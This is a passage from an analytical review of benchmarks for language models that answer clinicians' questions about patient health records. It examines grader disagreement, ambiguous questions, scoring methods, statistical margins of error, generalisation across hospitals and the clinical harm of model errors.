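| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Graders disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing context would leave most of the disagreement in place. For questions about records, this is a reason to state each question's time anchor and purpose before hiring more graders, although nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for them.

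### Does disagreement set a ceiling?

Models can score higher than the agreement between annotators, although researchers often treat that agreement as the upper limit. For *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this supposed limit with help from a professional search service. They found papers that asserted it but none that cited evidence for it. They also found 20 systems that had exceeded it, including systems for identifying medical terms in clinical notes and heart attacks in EHR text.

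A perfect model, like a perfect judge, would agree with one clinician more often than two clinicians agree with each other, because the errors of only one person, rather than two, would lower the agreement.

An imperfect model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two inconsistent annotators and trained a simple model on their labels. The model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model always chose the more likely label, but the annotators sometimes didn't. The model often still scored higher when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes. It could score lower when they relied on information it didn't have. The same could happen to a model that receives only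 the latest notes when clinicians read the whole record.

The myeloma agent also scored above the oncologists' raw agreement, averaging 86.1%, 79.5% and 65.1% over ten runs on the three levels of question, compared with agreement of 83.3%, 74.6% and 61.4%. Yet it seems to have made more serious errors than the oncologists. It could still score higher partly because the raw agreement figures count differently worded but equivalent answers as disagreements. A score above the experts' agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better than the experts.

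Disagreement among clinicians limits a model's score on questions of clinical judgment, but the limit is higher than the rate at which clinicians agree. Suppose 60% of specialists would choose one treatment and 40% another. Two randomly chosen specialists would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen specialist 60% of the time, which is the best a model can do without knowing which specialist wrote the reference.

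Borgohain and Mariathas describe the limit on agreement in medical evaluation as largely structural, but their data can't establish how much of it is permanent. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so a 60–40 split could reflect settled differences of opinion or physicians who would change their answers on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A benchmark team could separate the two explanations by having the same clinicians grade the same cases again a few weeks later.

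## Questions with more than one defensible answer

Two correct answers to the same question can differ, and a benchmark with a single reference answer marks one of them down. Sometimes the answers differ because the question is ambiguous, which clearer wording fixes. Rewording doesn't help when the notes conflict or lack the information needed to answer the question.

### Unclear questions, conflicting notes and missing information

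A doctor who asks "Any history of pancreatitis?" could mean every admission for suspected pancreatitis, only the attacks linked to alcohol, or just the latest admission. The table shows how Gemini's answer about the pancreatitis patient, which named the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022, would score under each reading.

| Reading | Events in the reference | Fact recall | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
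| Every admission | December 2020, May 2022, June 2022, August 2022 | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| Alcohol-related attacks | December 2020, May 2022 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Latest admission | August 2022 | 0/1 | 0/2 |

The notes don't conflict, so searching them again would not show which reading of the question is right. Only the doctor who asked can confirm that, although the reason for asking may help. For a patient with new abdominal pain, the first reading is the most useful.

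A clear question, such as when a patient arrived at the hospital, can have conflicting answers. Arrival time was one of the hardest questions in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), a study of heart patients. For example, the ambulance crew's handoff note might give 13:52, the triage note 14:05 and the nursing intake form 14:20. Unless a rule such as "use the earliest time" settles the matter, the best answer gives all three times and their sources.

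Clinicians who agree about the contents of a record and about the medicine can still disagree because they make different assumptions about missing information. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a program that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Suppose a trial requires normal kidney function and the patient's record contains no kidney test. One clinician rejects the patient because the record doesn't show that the requirement is met. Another accepts the patient provisionally and plans to order the test at the screening visit.

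### BRIE's alternative readings

Cahoon and colleagues tested how much unclear questions affect scores on BRIE, their benchmark, for which a model drafted the answers and physicians checked them. They sampled 100 questions and had a language model propose eight to ten other readings of each. The readings differed in time frame (the whole history or one admission), focus (test results or treatment, for example) and level of detail (from a single fact to a full account).

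For each reading, the model wrote a more specific question and answered it using dated facts from the patient's record. It took the role of a randomly chosen professional, such as a pharmacist, nurse or social worker, to vary the point of view. It then discarded implausible and overlapping readings and kept two to five per original question.

Four physicians reviewed the results. They accepted a reading if it made the original question more specific and its answer also correctly answered the original. They found at least one further valid reading for 87 of the 100 questions, with an average of 3.18.

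That number is high partly because BRIE gives the models shortened questions, without the details that would rule out other readings. The physicians also judged readings that a model had proposed and did not suggest their own. The 87 therefore measures how many questions allow another reading, which may be more than doctors would actually read differently.

Cahoon and colleagues then rescored the models' existing answers to these 87 questions against whichever valid reference gave the highest score. Average fact recall rose by 0.12 and fact precision by 0.14, which they also report as relative improvements of 31.4% and 45.4%. But average recall across BRIE's 38 combinations of model and set-up is about 0.69, so a gain of 0.12 is only a 17% improvement. The larger percentages probably come from averaging the relative gains of separate scores, which gives a lot of weight to scores that started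 near zero.

The best and worst systems kept their places. In the middle of the ranking, Kimi K2.6, given up to 180,000 tokens of recent notes, moved from 10th to 4th on recall. A small change in score can move a system that far, because 4th and 10th place on the full benchmark are only 0.016 apart, less than the margin of error of either score. Even with the best-fitting reference, the models left out relevant facts.

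### Why the best of several scores is higher

Scoring an answer against several references and keeping the best score raises the average, even if none of the references is a better reading of the question. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of containing any given fact, and the references have no facts in common. The table shows the model's average recall when only its best score counts.

| Number of references | Five facts in each | One fact in each |
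|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With four one-fact references, for example, the model gets full marks unless it misses all four facts, so its average is 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.99. BRIE's rescored questions had about four references each, counting the original. These references share facts, so luck would add less than the 0.19 in the five-fact column. The actual gain was 0.12, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it was luck.

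Cahoon and colleagues found a statistically significant gain for all 38 combinations, but their method nearly guaranteed this. The original reference remained one of the options, so a score could only rise or stay the same. The reported p-values are exactly what the test produces when every change is an increase.

The scoring may also have been generous because Cahoon and colleagues report each answer's highest recall and highest precision, which can come from different references. High recall is easier against a short reference, while high precision is easier against a long one. An answer could therefore do well on both measures without fitting any single reading.

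Repeating the scoring with invalid references could measure the effect of luck. These references would cover the same topic but answer a question that the original wording rules out, such as one about an earlier admission when the doctor asked about the latest. If they matched the valid references in number, length and overlap, any score gain from them would be due to luck. Only the extra gain from valid references would show that a single reference underestimates the models.

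Alternatively, a physician who hasn't seen the scores could decide which interpretation of the question a model's answer follows, and the program would then score the answer only against the reference for that interpretation. If average recall still rose by about 0.12, the underestimation would be real and not a result of choosing the reference by score.

An answer based on a valid alternative reading can still omit something important. If physicians accepted "alcohol-related attacks" as a reading of the pancreatitis question, Gemini's answer would score 1 on both measures. Yet Cahoon and colleagues use that answer to show how an omission could mislead a doctor.

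### Are hard questions really ambiguous?

Matheson and colleagues argue that hard questions about records usually have one right answer, but that finding it takes work. Their evidence comes from a US heart registry, a national database for which trained staff (abstractors) fill in a standard form from each patient's record. To produce 4,214 reference answers, two certified abstractors independently answered up to 232 questions about each of 25 patients. They agreed on about 98% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

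Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Overall, 89.6% of the answers matched the reference fully or partly. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | What the question asks for | Questions | Average accuracy |
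|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient received a drug or had a particular event | 62 | 96.1% |
| Clinical presence | Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | A detail to copy, such as a name | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | A number, such as the patient's weight | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | A judgment based on several sources | 22 | 76.6% |
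| Event timing | The correct date and time of an event | 4 | 62.0% |

The lowest scores were 12% on the reason for the visit to the catheterization lab, where doctors examine and treat the heart's arteries, and 20% on the arrival time. Matheson and colleagues argue that if these scores reflected real disagreement about the truth, the abstractors should have disagreed nearly as often. The abstractors rarely disagreed, so the authors think it more likely that the information is scattered and sometimes contradictory, and that people are better at reconciling it.

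Matheson and colleagues did not record agreement by category, so their study can't show how often the abstractors disagreed on the hard questions. A disagreement rate of 2% means about 84 disagreements among the 4,214 answers. The two hardest questions had 25 answers each, so the abstractors could have disagreed about all 50 and still have reached 98% agreement overall. They acknowledge that the many easy questions raise the average and that their data don't settle the matter.

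The same numbers support the weaker claim that human disagreement can't explain most of the model's errors, though it might explain most of them on a few questions. About 9% of the model's answers, or roughly 380, did not match the reference. The abstractors disagreed on at most 84 of these, so at least three-quarters of the model's errors were on questions where two people had independently found the same answer. In the two hardest categories, the model made roughly 160 errors, and by the same reasoning the abstractors agreed on the answer in at least 75 of those cases.

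Agreement between these abstractors also doesn't prove that a question has only one defensible answer. Both had the same certification, and their training may have taught them which arrival time to choose when the notes conflict. The model received the registry's written definitions but not that training. The study defines "clinical interpretation" questions as those on which trained abstractors could reasonably disagree, which fits poorly with the claim that its hard questions aren't ambiguous.

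The figure for event timing is especially weak because it averages only four questions, which scored 20%, 60%, 80% and 88%. Without the lowest-scoring question, on arrival time, the average would be 76%, almost the same as for clinical interpretation. The model also had to search the whole record for three of the four timing questions, whereas for most other questions it received only selected documents, so part of the difficulty may come from the amount of text. The drop from medication and event flags to clinical interpretation is better supported because it is based on 84 questions.

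Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. Carta's abstractors produced the reference answers. The company may benefit from evidence that its abstractors are reliable and that models can't yet replace them. This is another reason to want the agreement figures for each category, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* reports that agreement between oncologists fell from a kappa of 0.69 on the simplest questions to 0.57 on the most complex.

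Both studies may be right about their own questions. A registry defines its terms so that different hospitals fill in the form the same way. The myeloma questions include judgments that have no such definition, such as whether the cancer or its treatment is the greater risk. Readers can therefore tell whether a question is ambiguous only from several people's independent answers, reported question by question, and not from how difficult the question is for a model.

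### Rewriting or dropping the question

Rewriting a question to state its time frame, focus and level of detail removes most unclear wording. Cahoon and colleagues already have a specific question for each valid reading, so they could ask the models those questions directly. But doctors ask short questions, and a good tool has to work out what they need, which a benchmark of only detailed questions would not test.

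A question can also include a rule for missing or conflicting information, but a model may not follow it. The VERDICT paper tested this with two other trial-matching systems, each running on GPT-5 and on GPT-5 mini. It defined rules for missing information and measured how often the systems reached the decision the rules required.

| What the systems received | Decisions that followed the rules |
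|---|---|
| The record and the trial's requirements | 63% to 70% |
| The rules as well | 65% to 68% |
| The rules already applied to each requirement | 71% to 81% |

Adding the rules to the prompt made almost no difference. Having the systems work through the requirements one at a time helped, but they still reached the wrong decision at least 19% of the time. If a benchmark's reference answers depend on such a rule, a model may score low because it failed to apply the rule, even though it read the record correctly.

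Dropping ambiguous questions makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, but it can remove most of a benchmark. If 87% of BRIE's questions have more than one valid reading, as the sample suggests, only about 66 of the 508 would remain. Those 66 would probably be easier than average, since questions about a single, precisely named event leave less room for interpretation. The myeloma benchmark lost only 6.2% of its questions because its researchers used a much narrower criterion, dropping those without a clear answer in the record.

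### Accepting several answers

A benchmark can keep an unclear question and accept a correct answer to any reasonable reading of it. Clinicians should list the readings before they see the models' answers, because otherwise they may add one to excuse a mistake. For each answer, recall and precision should be calculated against the same reference. Reporting the score against the original reference as well lets readers see how much the extra references add.

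Accepting any of several answers works less well when the notes conflict. If the notes give three arrival times and the benchmark accepts any of them, a model that used only the triage note gets full marks without detecting the conflict. It would be better to list all three times in the reference answer and give full credit only to answers that report the disagreement. If the registry has a rule for choosing among the times, the reference answer should state which one the rule selects.

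### Giving credit for not answering

When the record doesn't contain the answer, a model should say so. Ordinary accuracy scoring doesn't reward this, because a guess might be right and declining scores zero. Matheson and colleagues told their model to decline when unsure, but it declined only 43 times in 4,214 (1.0%), and 4.9% of the time on the four timing questions.

One solution is to subtract marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75, so the model scores higher on average by declining when it is less than 75% sure.

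Two registry questions show the difference this makes. The numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Matheson and colleagues report.

| Question | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Points per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient will have bypass surgery after leaving the hospital | 17 | 1 | 6 | 70.8% | 0.58 |
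| Whether disease affects several heart vessels | 18 | 7 | 0 | 72.0% | −0.12 |

The model is equally accurate on both questions, but a doctor who relied on its answers would be misled once on the first and seven times on the second. The penalty of 3 is only an example, and the right size depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer.

A model should not earn full marks for declining to answer if the information is in the record. The abstractors found an answer to the bypass question for all six patients for whom the model declined, so declining was safe but unhelpful in those cases. When the notes conflict, an answer that names the conflicting entries should also score higher than one that only declines.

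### Scoring against a spread of answers

Clinicians can agree on what a question is asking, read the same evidence, and still disagree on the answer. For such questions, a benchmark can keep all the clinicians' answers and compare the model's answers with their distribution. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for health messages and short case descriptions, most of which involve no patient record. Emergency physicians rated how urgently each person needed care on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going straight to the emergency department. They could choose two neighboring levels if both were defensible.

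Five physicians rated most of the cases. The benchmark separates 697 consensus cases from 217 on which the physicians were divided. Agreement on the divided cases was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.04). For these cases, Linzmayer and colleagues asked 12 models each question five times and measured how many levels, on average, a model's answers would have to move to match the distribution of the physicians' ratings. If the physicians split evenly between two neighboring levels and a model always chose one of them, the distance would be 0.5.

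The models' average distances ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. With so few answers, five physicians and five model runs would differ by about 0.25 on average even if all their answers were drawn from the same even split between two neighboring levels. The models' distances were much larger, so the mismatch is unlikely to be just noise.

For the most divided cases, a single reference answer would have been close to arbitrary. Another expert who reviewed 20 of them agreed with the physicians' median answer in only six. However, comparing a model's repeated answers with the spread of physicians' answers rewards inconsistency, because a model that picks a different level each time can match a divided panel better than one that always picks the same level and explains why others might disagree. It would be better to ask the model for the probability of each answer and compare those probabilities with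 the physicians' answers.

Matheson and colleagues suggest a similar approach to training, in which the model is pushed to work harder on finding the answer when people agree on a question, and trained to produce a range of defensible answers when people disagree. The main obstacle for a health-record benchmark is that each extra opinion requires another clinician to read the file.

### How much an ambiguous item should count

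How a benchmark treats ambiguous items can change a result more than any improvement to the model. In one of VERDICT's tests, GPT-5 judged 552 pairs, each made up of an invented patient and a real trial, under five differently worded sets of instructions, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. To check these answers, a clinician judged 32 of the pairs. Three-quarters of those were chosen because at least one of two matching systems disagreed with the reference answer.

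The clinician's first verdict matched the reference on 17 pairs. For the other 15, the clinician reconsidered after seeing GPT-5's reasoning, changed four verdicts to match the reference, kept one, and marked ten as ambiguous because both answers were defensible. Many of these involved missing information. The clinician wrote in one comment that the reference was "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit."

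| How the ten ambiguous pairs count | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| As disagreements | 21/32 = 65.6% |
| As half agreements | 26/32 = 81.3% |
| As full agreements | 31/32 = 96.9% |

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports only the last two figures, omitting the first because the clinician had accepted the reference's reading as defensible. That is a good reason not to call those ten references wrong, but the clinician's original answers were defensible too. Counting the pairs as full agreements therefore hides that a system could give a reasonable answer and still lose the mark. The paper is also inconsistent about its main result, which is the half-credit figure in the text and the full-credit figure in a table.

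Kappa also depends on this choice. After adjusting for the large share of disputed pairs in the sample, the researchers estimate a kappa of 0.67 with half credit and 0.97 with full credit. Because the sample is so small, the half-credit value could be from 0.18 to 0.93.

VERDICT's own accuracy also depends on how missing information is treated. On a second set of 363 pairs, it disagreed with the official reference on 59, for an accuracy of 83.7%. The researchers traced 31 of the 59 disagreements to missing information that VERDICT and the reference had treated differently. Counting those 31 answers as correct would raise VERDICT's accuracy to 92.3%.

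## How far a score applies to other patients and to hospital use

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how well the model will perform on the hospital's own patients, none of whom are in the benchmark. A score may not reliably predict this, even if every reference answer is right and the grading is fair.

### Many questions about few patients

Ten questions about one patient provide less information than one question about each of ten patients, since a model that misreads a record once may misread it again. Statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect:

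design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here *m* is the number of questions per patient and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on questions about the same patient. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample, which is the number of unrelated questions that would measure the model equally precisely. The effective sample equals the total number of questions if *r* is 0. If *r* is 1, a model gets either all or none of a patient's questions right, so questions about 100 patients give an effective sample of only 100.

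The myeloma benchmark has 469 questions about 100 patients, an average of 4.69 per patient. If *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3.69 × 0.1 = 1.369 and the effective sample size is 469 / 1.369, or about 343. The table repeats the calculation for other benchmarks. Its last two columns give the 95% margin of error on a score of 80%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Patients | Effective sample | Margin if questions were unrelated | Margin if *r* is 0.1 |
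|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myeloma, Munich | 469 | 100 | 343 | 3.6 points | 4.2 points |
| ClinicalBench | 400 | 43 | 219 | 3.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Finnish breast cancer records | 1,664 | 183 | 920 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| *ObGynLongBench* | 1,500 | 976 (pregnancies) | 1,424 | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |

ClinicalBench loses almost half of its 400 questions this way. Writing more questions about the same 43 patients would help only a little, because the effective sample can never exceed the number of patients divided by *r*, or 430 here. (The heart registry study's 4,214 answers about 25 patients would count as about 237.)

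The value of 0.1 for *r* is an assumption, but *ObGynLongBench* offers a rough check. *r* is roughly a model's accuracy on a patient's second question when it got the first right, minus its accuracy when it got the first wrong. This difference was about 0.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.01 for Gemini-3-Flash. Both estimates come from 240 patients and could be off by more than 0.1. *r* evidently depends on the model as well as the records.

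Published margins of error often ignore the grouping of questions by patient. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* accounts for it when comparing systems, by resampling whole patients, but not in its intervals for single scores. If *r* is 0.1, the agent's published interval of 76.4% to 82.8% would widen to about 75.9% to 83.3%. Cahoon and colleagues used resampling to calculate BRIE's intervals but don't say whether they resampled questions or patients.

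### Other hospitals

The design effect accounts for chance in which patients a hospital's sample includes, but not for differences between hospitals. Most of these benchmarks use records from only one hospital. BRIE and MedAlign come from Stanford, and the Finnish questions come from a single hospital region. DiSCQ, EHRNoteQA, ClinicalBench, and Soni and Demner-Fushman's ArchEHR-QA all use MIMIC, so a model that does well on all four has still been tested on only one hospital's style of notes.

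Grading more questions from one hospital makes the model's score there more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between hospitals. If a model's true accuracy varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, about one pair of hospitals in 20 would differ by more than 11 points.

Tests at a second site are rare. The myeloma researchers ran one on MIMIC patients without adapting any of the systems, even though those patients' notes were in English, not German. The scores below come from the April version of the study.

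| System | Munich (469 questions, 100 patients) | MIMIC (89 questions, 20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that plans its searches | 79.6% (1st) | 84.9% (1st) |
| Reads as much of the record as fits | 75.8% (2nd) | 74.1% (4th) |
| Searches repeatedly | 75.4% (3rd) | 77.9% (3rd) |
| Searches once | 71.5% (4th) | 79.2% (2nd) |

The agent ranked first at both sites, but the other three systems finished in the opposite order at the second site, so the paper's conclusion that the ranking held is true only of first place. A hospital choosing among the three simpler systems would have picked a different one at each site. With 20 patients, all of these differences could be due to chance, including the agent's win. If all four systems were equally good, the agent would still come first again a quarter of the time.

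The test also changed less than it would have in a move to another hospital, because the question templates were the same and two of the Munich oncologists supplied the answers. Doctors in Boston might have asked different questions or distinguished relapse from stable disease differently.

Benchmark records can also differ from the hospital files they came from. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* reports 95.3% accuracy for its best model on "complete" records, but the authority that supplied the data had extracted only information relevant to breast cancer. The median record had 1,792 words. The prompts also listed the possible answers. An oncologist labeled the data twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 242 questions (12.6%) on which the labels differed. Dropping these questions removes many doubtful reference answers, but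 clinicians will still ask questions like them. If the model had failed on all 242, its accuracy would have been 83.2%.

### Ageing and leakage

A reference answer with a time anchor doesn't go out of date, because later notes can't change what the record contained at that moment. But the records become less typical of current ones over time. For example, clinicians wrote MIMIC's notes before hospitals began using language models to draft notes, and a model that reads MIMIC's notes well may handle newer ones differently.

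A model can also score well by remembering a benchmark's questions or records if they leaked into its training data. Signed data agreements make this less likely for hospital records but don't rule it out, because researchers also train models on the same collections. Stanford uses the collection of notes from which BRIE was built to develop AI models, so Cahoon and colleagues chose patients only from the part set aside for testing.

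They also tested whether questions that no clinician had reviewed could replace the benchmark. They ran the same question-writing procedure on 100 patients admitted in 2026 and kept all 1,000 resulting questions. They then tested one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on three sets of questions and averaged its scores over four ways of giving it the record.

| Set | Questions | Reviewed by physicians | Fact recall | Fact precision |
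|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIE | 508 | Yes, and filtered | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| BRIE before filtering | 675 | Yes, but not filtered | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| New questions from 2026 | 1,000 | No | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The new set is about as hard for this model as the old one. The drop of 0.03 may be due to chance. If recall varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and *r* is again 0.1, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.04.

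The result doesn't show that the new reference answers are right. A false fact in a reference lowers recall, and a missing fact lowers precision. If 4% of the facts in the new references were false and the model never repeated them, recall would fall from 0.73 to 0.70, as it did. Patients with more complicated histories could cause the same drop. An average can also stay the same while the references get worse, if the questions become easier or the model makes the same mistakes as the references.

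The middle row of the table shows that average recall depends little on item quality. Physicians' reviews led to the removal of 167 of the 675 items, but average recall stayed at 0.73, so the removed items must have scored about the same as the rest. Most had irrelevant questions, which a model can answer as well as any others. Only 42 were removed because neither physician accepted the answer. Even if recall on those 42 had been as low as 0.50, they would have lowered the overall average by just 0.01. Having physicians review 100 of the new items would provide better evidence about the reference answers than any recall score.

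The experiment couldn't detect leakage either, because Cahoon and colleagues had not yet released BRIE and Qwen had little chance to learn its answers. The comparison could reveal leakage later, if a new model does much better on the old questions than on fresh ones. The experiment also involved only one hospital. Cahoon and colleagues suggest that other hospitals could run the procedure on their own records, but acknowledge that its results may not carry over to places with different patients and ways of writing notes.

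### Errors and harm

An accuracy score counts a wrong tumor size and a wrong breast as one error each, although naming the wrong breast could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. For the Finnish study, an oncologist therefore reviewed all 78 answers that the grading program had marked wrong for the best model, Llama-3.1-70B. An error was considered clinically significant if it could influence diagnosis, treatment or other care.

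| Oncologist's verdict | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 48 | 2.9% |
| Clinically insignificant error | 15 | 0.9% |
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |

Accuracy rises slightly, to 96.2%, if the 15 correct answers are counted. But about three-quarters of the remaining errors, which make up 3.8% of answers, were clinically significant. (The myeloma agent's errors were also more often serious than the oncologists' disagreements.) With about nine questions per patient, about 23% of patients would have at least one significant error if these errors were spread at random. If they were concentrated in a few difficult records, fewer patients would be affected, but a doctor asking about one of those records would be misled repeatedly.

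The oncologist had also written the reference labels. These were hidden during the review, but someone who misread a pathology report the first time could misread it the same way again. The review also left out the 1,586 answers that the program had marked correct. If 1% of those contained a clinically significant error that was also in the reference, the review would have missed about 16 errors.

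The researchers also asked every question in a second wording with the same meaning. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was similar with both wordings, at 95.3% for the first and 94.2% for the second, but in 38 cases the program marked one answer right and the other wrong. The oncologist found a clinically significant error in 16 of these pairs and an insignificant one in 19. In the other three, the oncologist judged the answer the program had marked wrong to be correct. Some of the 16 errors are also among the 48, so the two counts can't be added. A doctor normally asks once, and so can't tell whether another wording would have produced a different answer.

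Even a count of clinically significant errors measures only potential harm. Actual harm also depends on whether the clinician notices the error and what decision they base on the answer. A doctor who has just read the pathology report will probably notice a wrong tumor type. It is much easier to miss that an answer leaves out something from a six-year-old note, and such an omission could also go undetected in OpenAI's safety ratings, for which no reference answers were reported.

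### What Stanford measured in use

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three months of ChatEHR, which Stanford opened to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. In that time, 1,075 people completed the training and used ChatEHR in more than 23,000 sessions. Of the requests, 30% were for summaries and 28% were for particular information in the record, such as recent chemotherapy.

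A language model checked 719 of the summaries against the patients' records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim. The average had been 2.49 in a July pilot.

These figures may be too high. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of automatic check on Scout, a similar tool at Duke University's hospitals, and then had people review the check's verdicts on five outputs (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The model judge had flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but the reviewers found that 11 of the 17 were supported. If the same share of ChatEHR's flagged claims were false alarms, its average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8. Five outputs are too few for a reliable correction, and the two tools were checked by different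 models. The check also ignores omissions, which BRIE suggests are the more common problem.

Benchmark results influenced which models Stanford offered in ChatEHR, but Shah and colleagues don't report whether models with higher scores did better in use. They conclude that benchmarks were not enough for monitoring the chat tool, because nobody can list in advance everything clinicians will ask. Ten of the 20 most common tasks matched a task in MedHELM, the set of medical benchmarks Stanford had used, but a match doesn't mean that a model's MedHELM score predicts its performance on the corresponding task.

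In BRIE, which uses records from the same hospital, 0.8% of the facts in models' answers lacked support in the record. Scout's outputs averaged 37 claims each. If ChatEHR's summaries are about as long, BRIE's rate would predict 0.3 unsupported claims per summary, far below the 2.33 that Stanford's judge found. The models, tasks and checking methods all differed, so this rough comparison doesn't prove that BRIE is wrong, but it does mean that a hospital couldn't have used BRIE's figure to forecast its own rate of unsupported claims.

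Users' ratings don't reliably show how well a system performs in hospital use. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, two-thirds of it positive, and a user who doesn't know that an answer left out an admission has no reason to complain. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that feedback on an assistant at a European university hospital declined after the pilot, even as 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations.

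Testing is easier for tools that do one fixed job. Stanford has seven of these "automations," one of which looks for patients who may qualify for hospice care. The hospital builds a set of clinician-checked answers for each new automation and repeats the test whenever the underlying model changes. Clinicians who used the hospice tool agreed with 81% of the suggestions they gave feedback on. Each job needs its own test because results can differ widely between jobs. In two earlier pilots, two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the shift summaries written for nurses.

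### Decisions and outcomes

A search for studies linking benchmark scores to clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes found none. The closest is Gao and colleagues' trial, in which 20 clinicians and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion. They did five with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. The typical time was 9.7 minutes with the record system alone and 6.0 minutes with Scout, a 37.6% reduction.

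Senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced each result scored them from 0 to 10.

| Quality | Average difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

The gain in completeness is notable because BRIE's models left out more than a fifth of the reference facts. People searching a record under time pressure also miss things, so a model with a recall of 0.75 can still help someone who would have found fewer facts without it. To measure this benefit, a benchmark would need to compare models with clinicians answering the same questions in the time they normally have, as well as with a reference answer.

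The trial is a limited guide to patient care. The participants filled in forms about patients they weren't treating and had instructions to verify Scout's output. The physicians who scored the results had also designed the tasks. Gao and colleagues report no benchmark score for Scout, so the trial can't show whether a better score would have meant a larger benefit.

Scout's later use was much broader. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks over 11 months. They wrote 46,485 different prompts, nearly a hundred times as many as BRIE has questions. The study did not assess the quality of the answers or what happened to the patients.

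The tool also changed during that period. Duke phased out searches of a patient's entire history in favor of a two-year window. The median cost was $1.51 for a full-history search and $0.13 for a 30-day search. A two-year search in January 2023 would miss the pancreatitis patient's December 2020 episode unless a later note mentioned it. A benchmark score based on the full record would no longer apply to such a tool, even if the model were the same.

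Other trials may not show whether tools with higher benchmark scores lead to better care. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is a randomized trial whose main outcome is doctors' self-reported workload, with patients' experience as an exploratory measure. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to tools with different benchmark scores and compare their decisions or their patients' health.

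Measuring differences in patient outcomes would require a very large trial because serious harm from a missed fact is presumably rare. If such harm affected 1% of patients with one tool and 0.8% with a better one, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Duke's users ran Scout on the records of 37,002 patients in 11 months, so a few large hospital systems together could supply enough patients. Doctors' decisions would be easier to study, for example by measuring how often doctors given each tool order the right test for a patient whose record contains a crucial old result.
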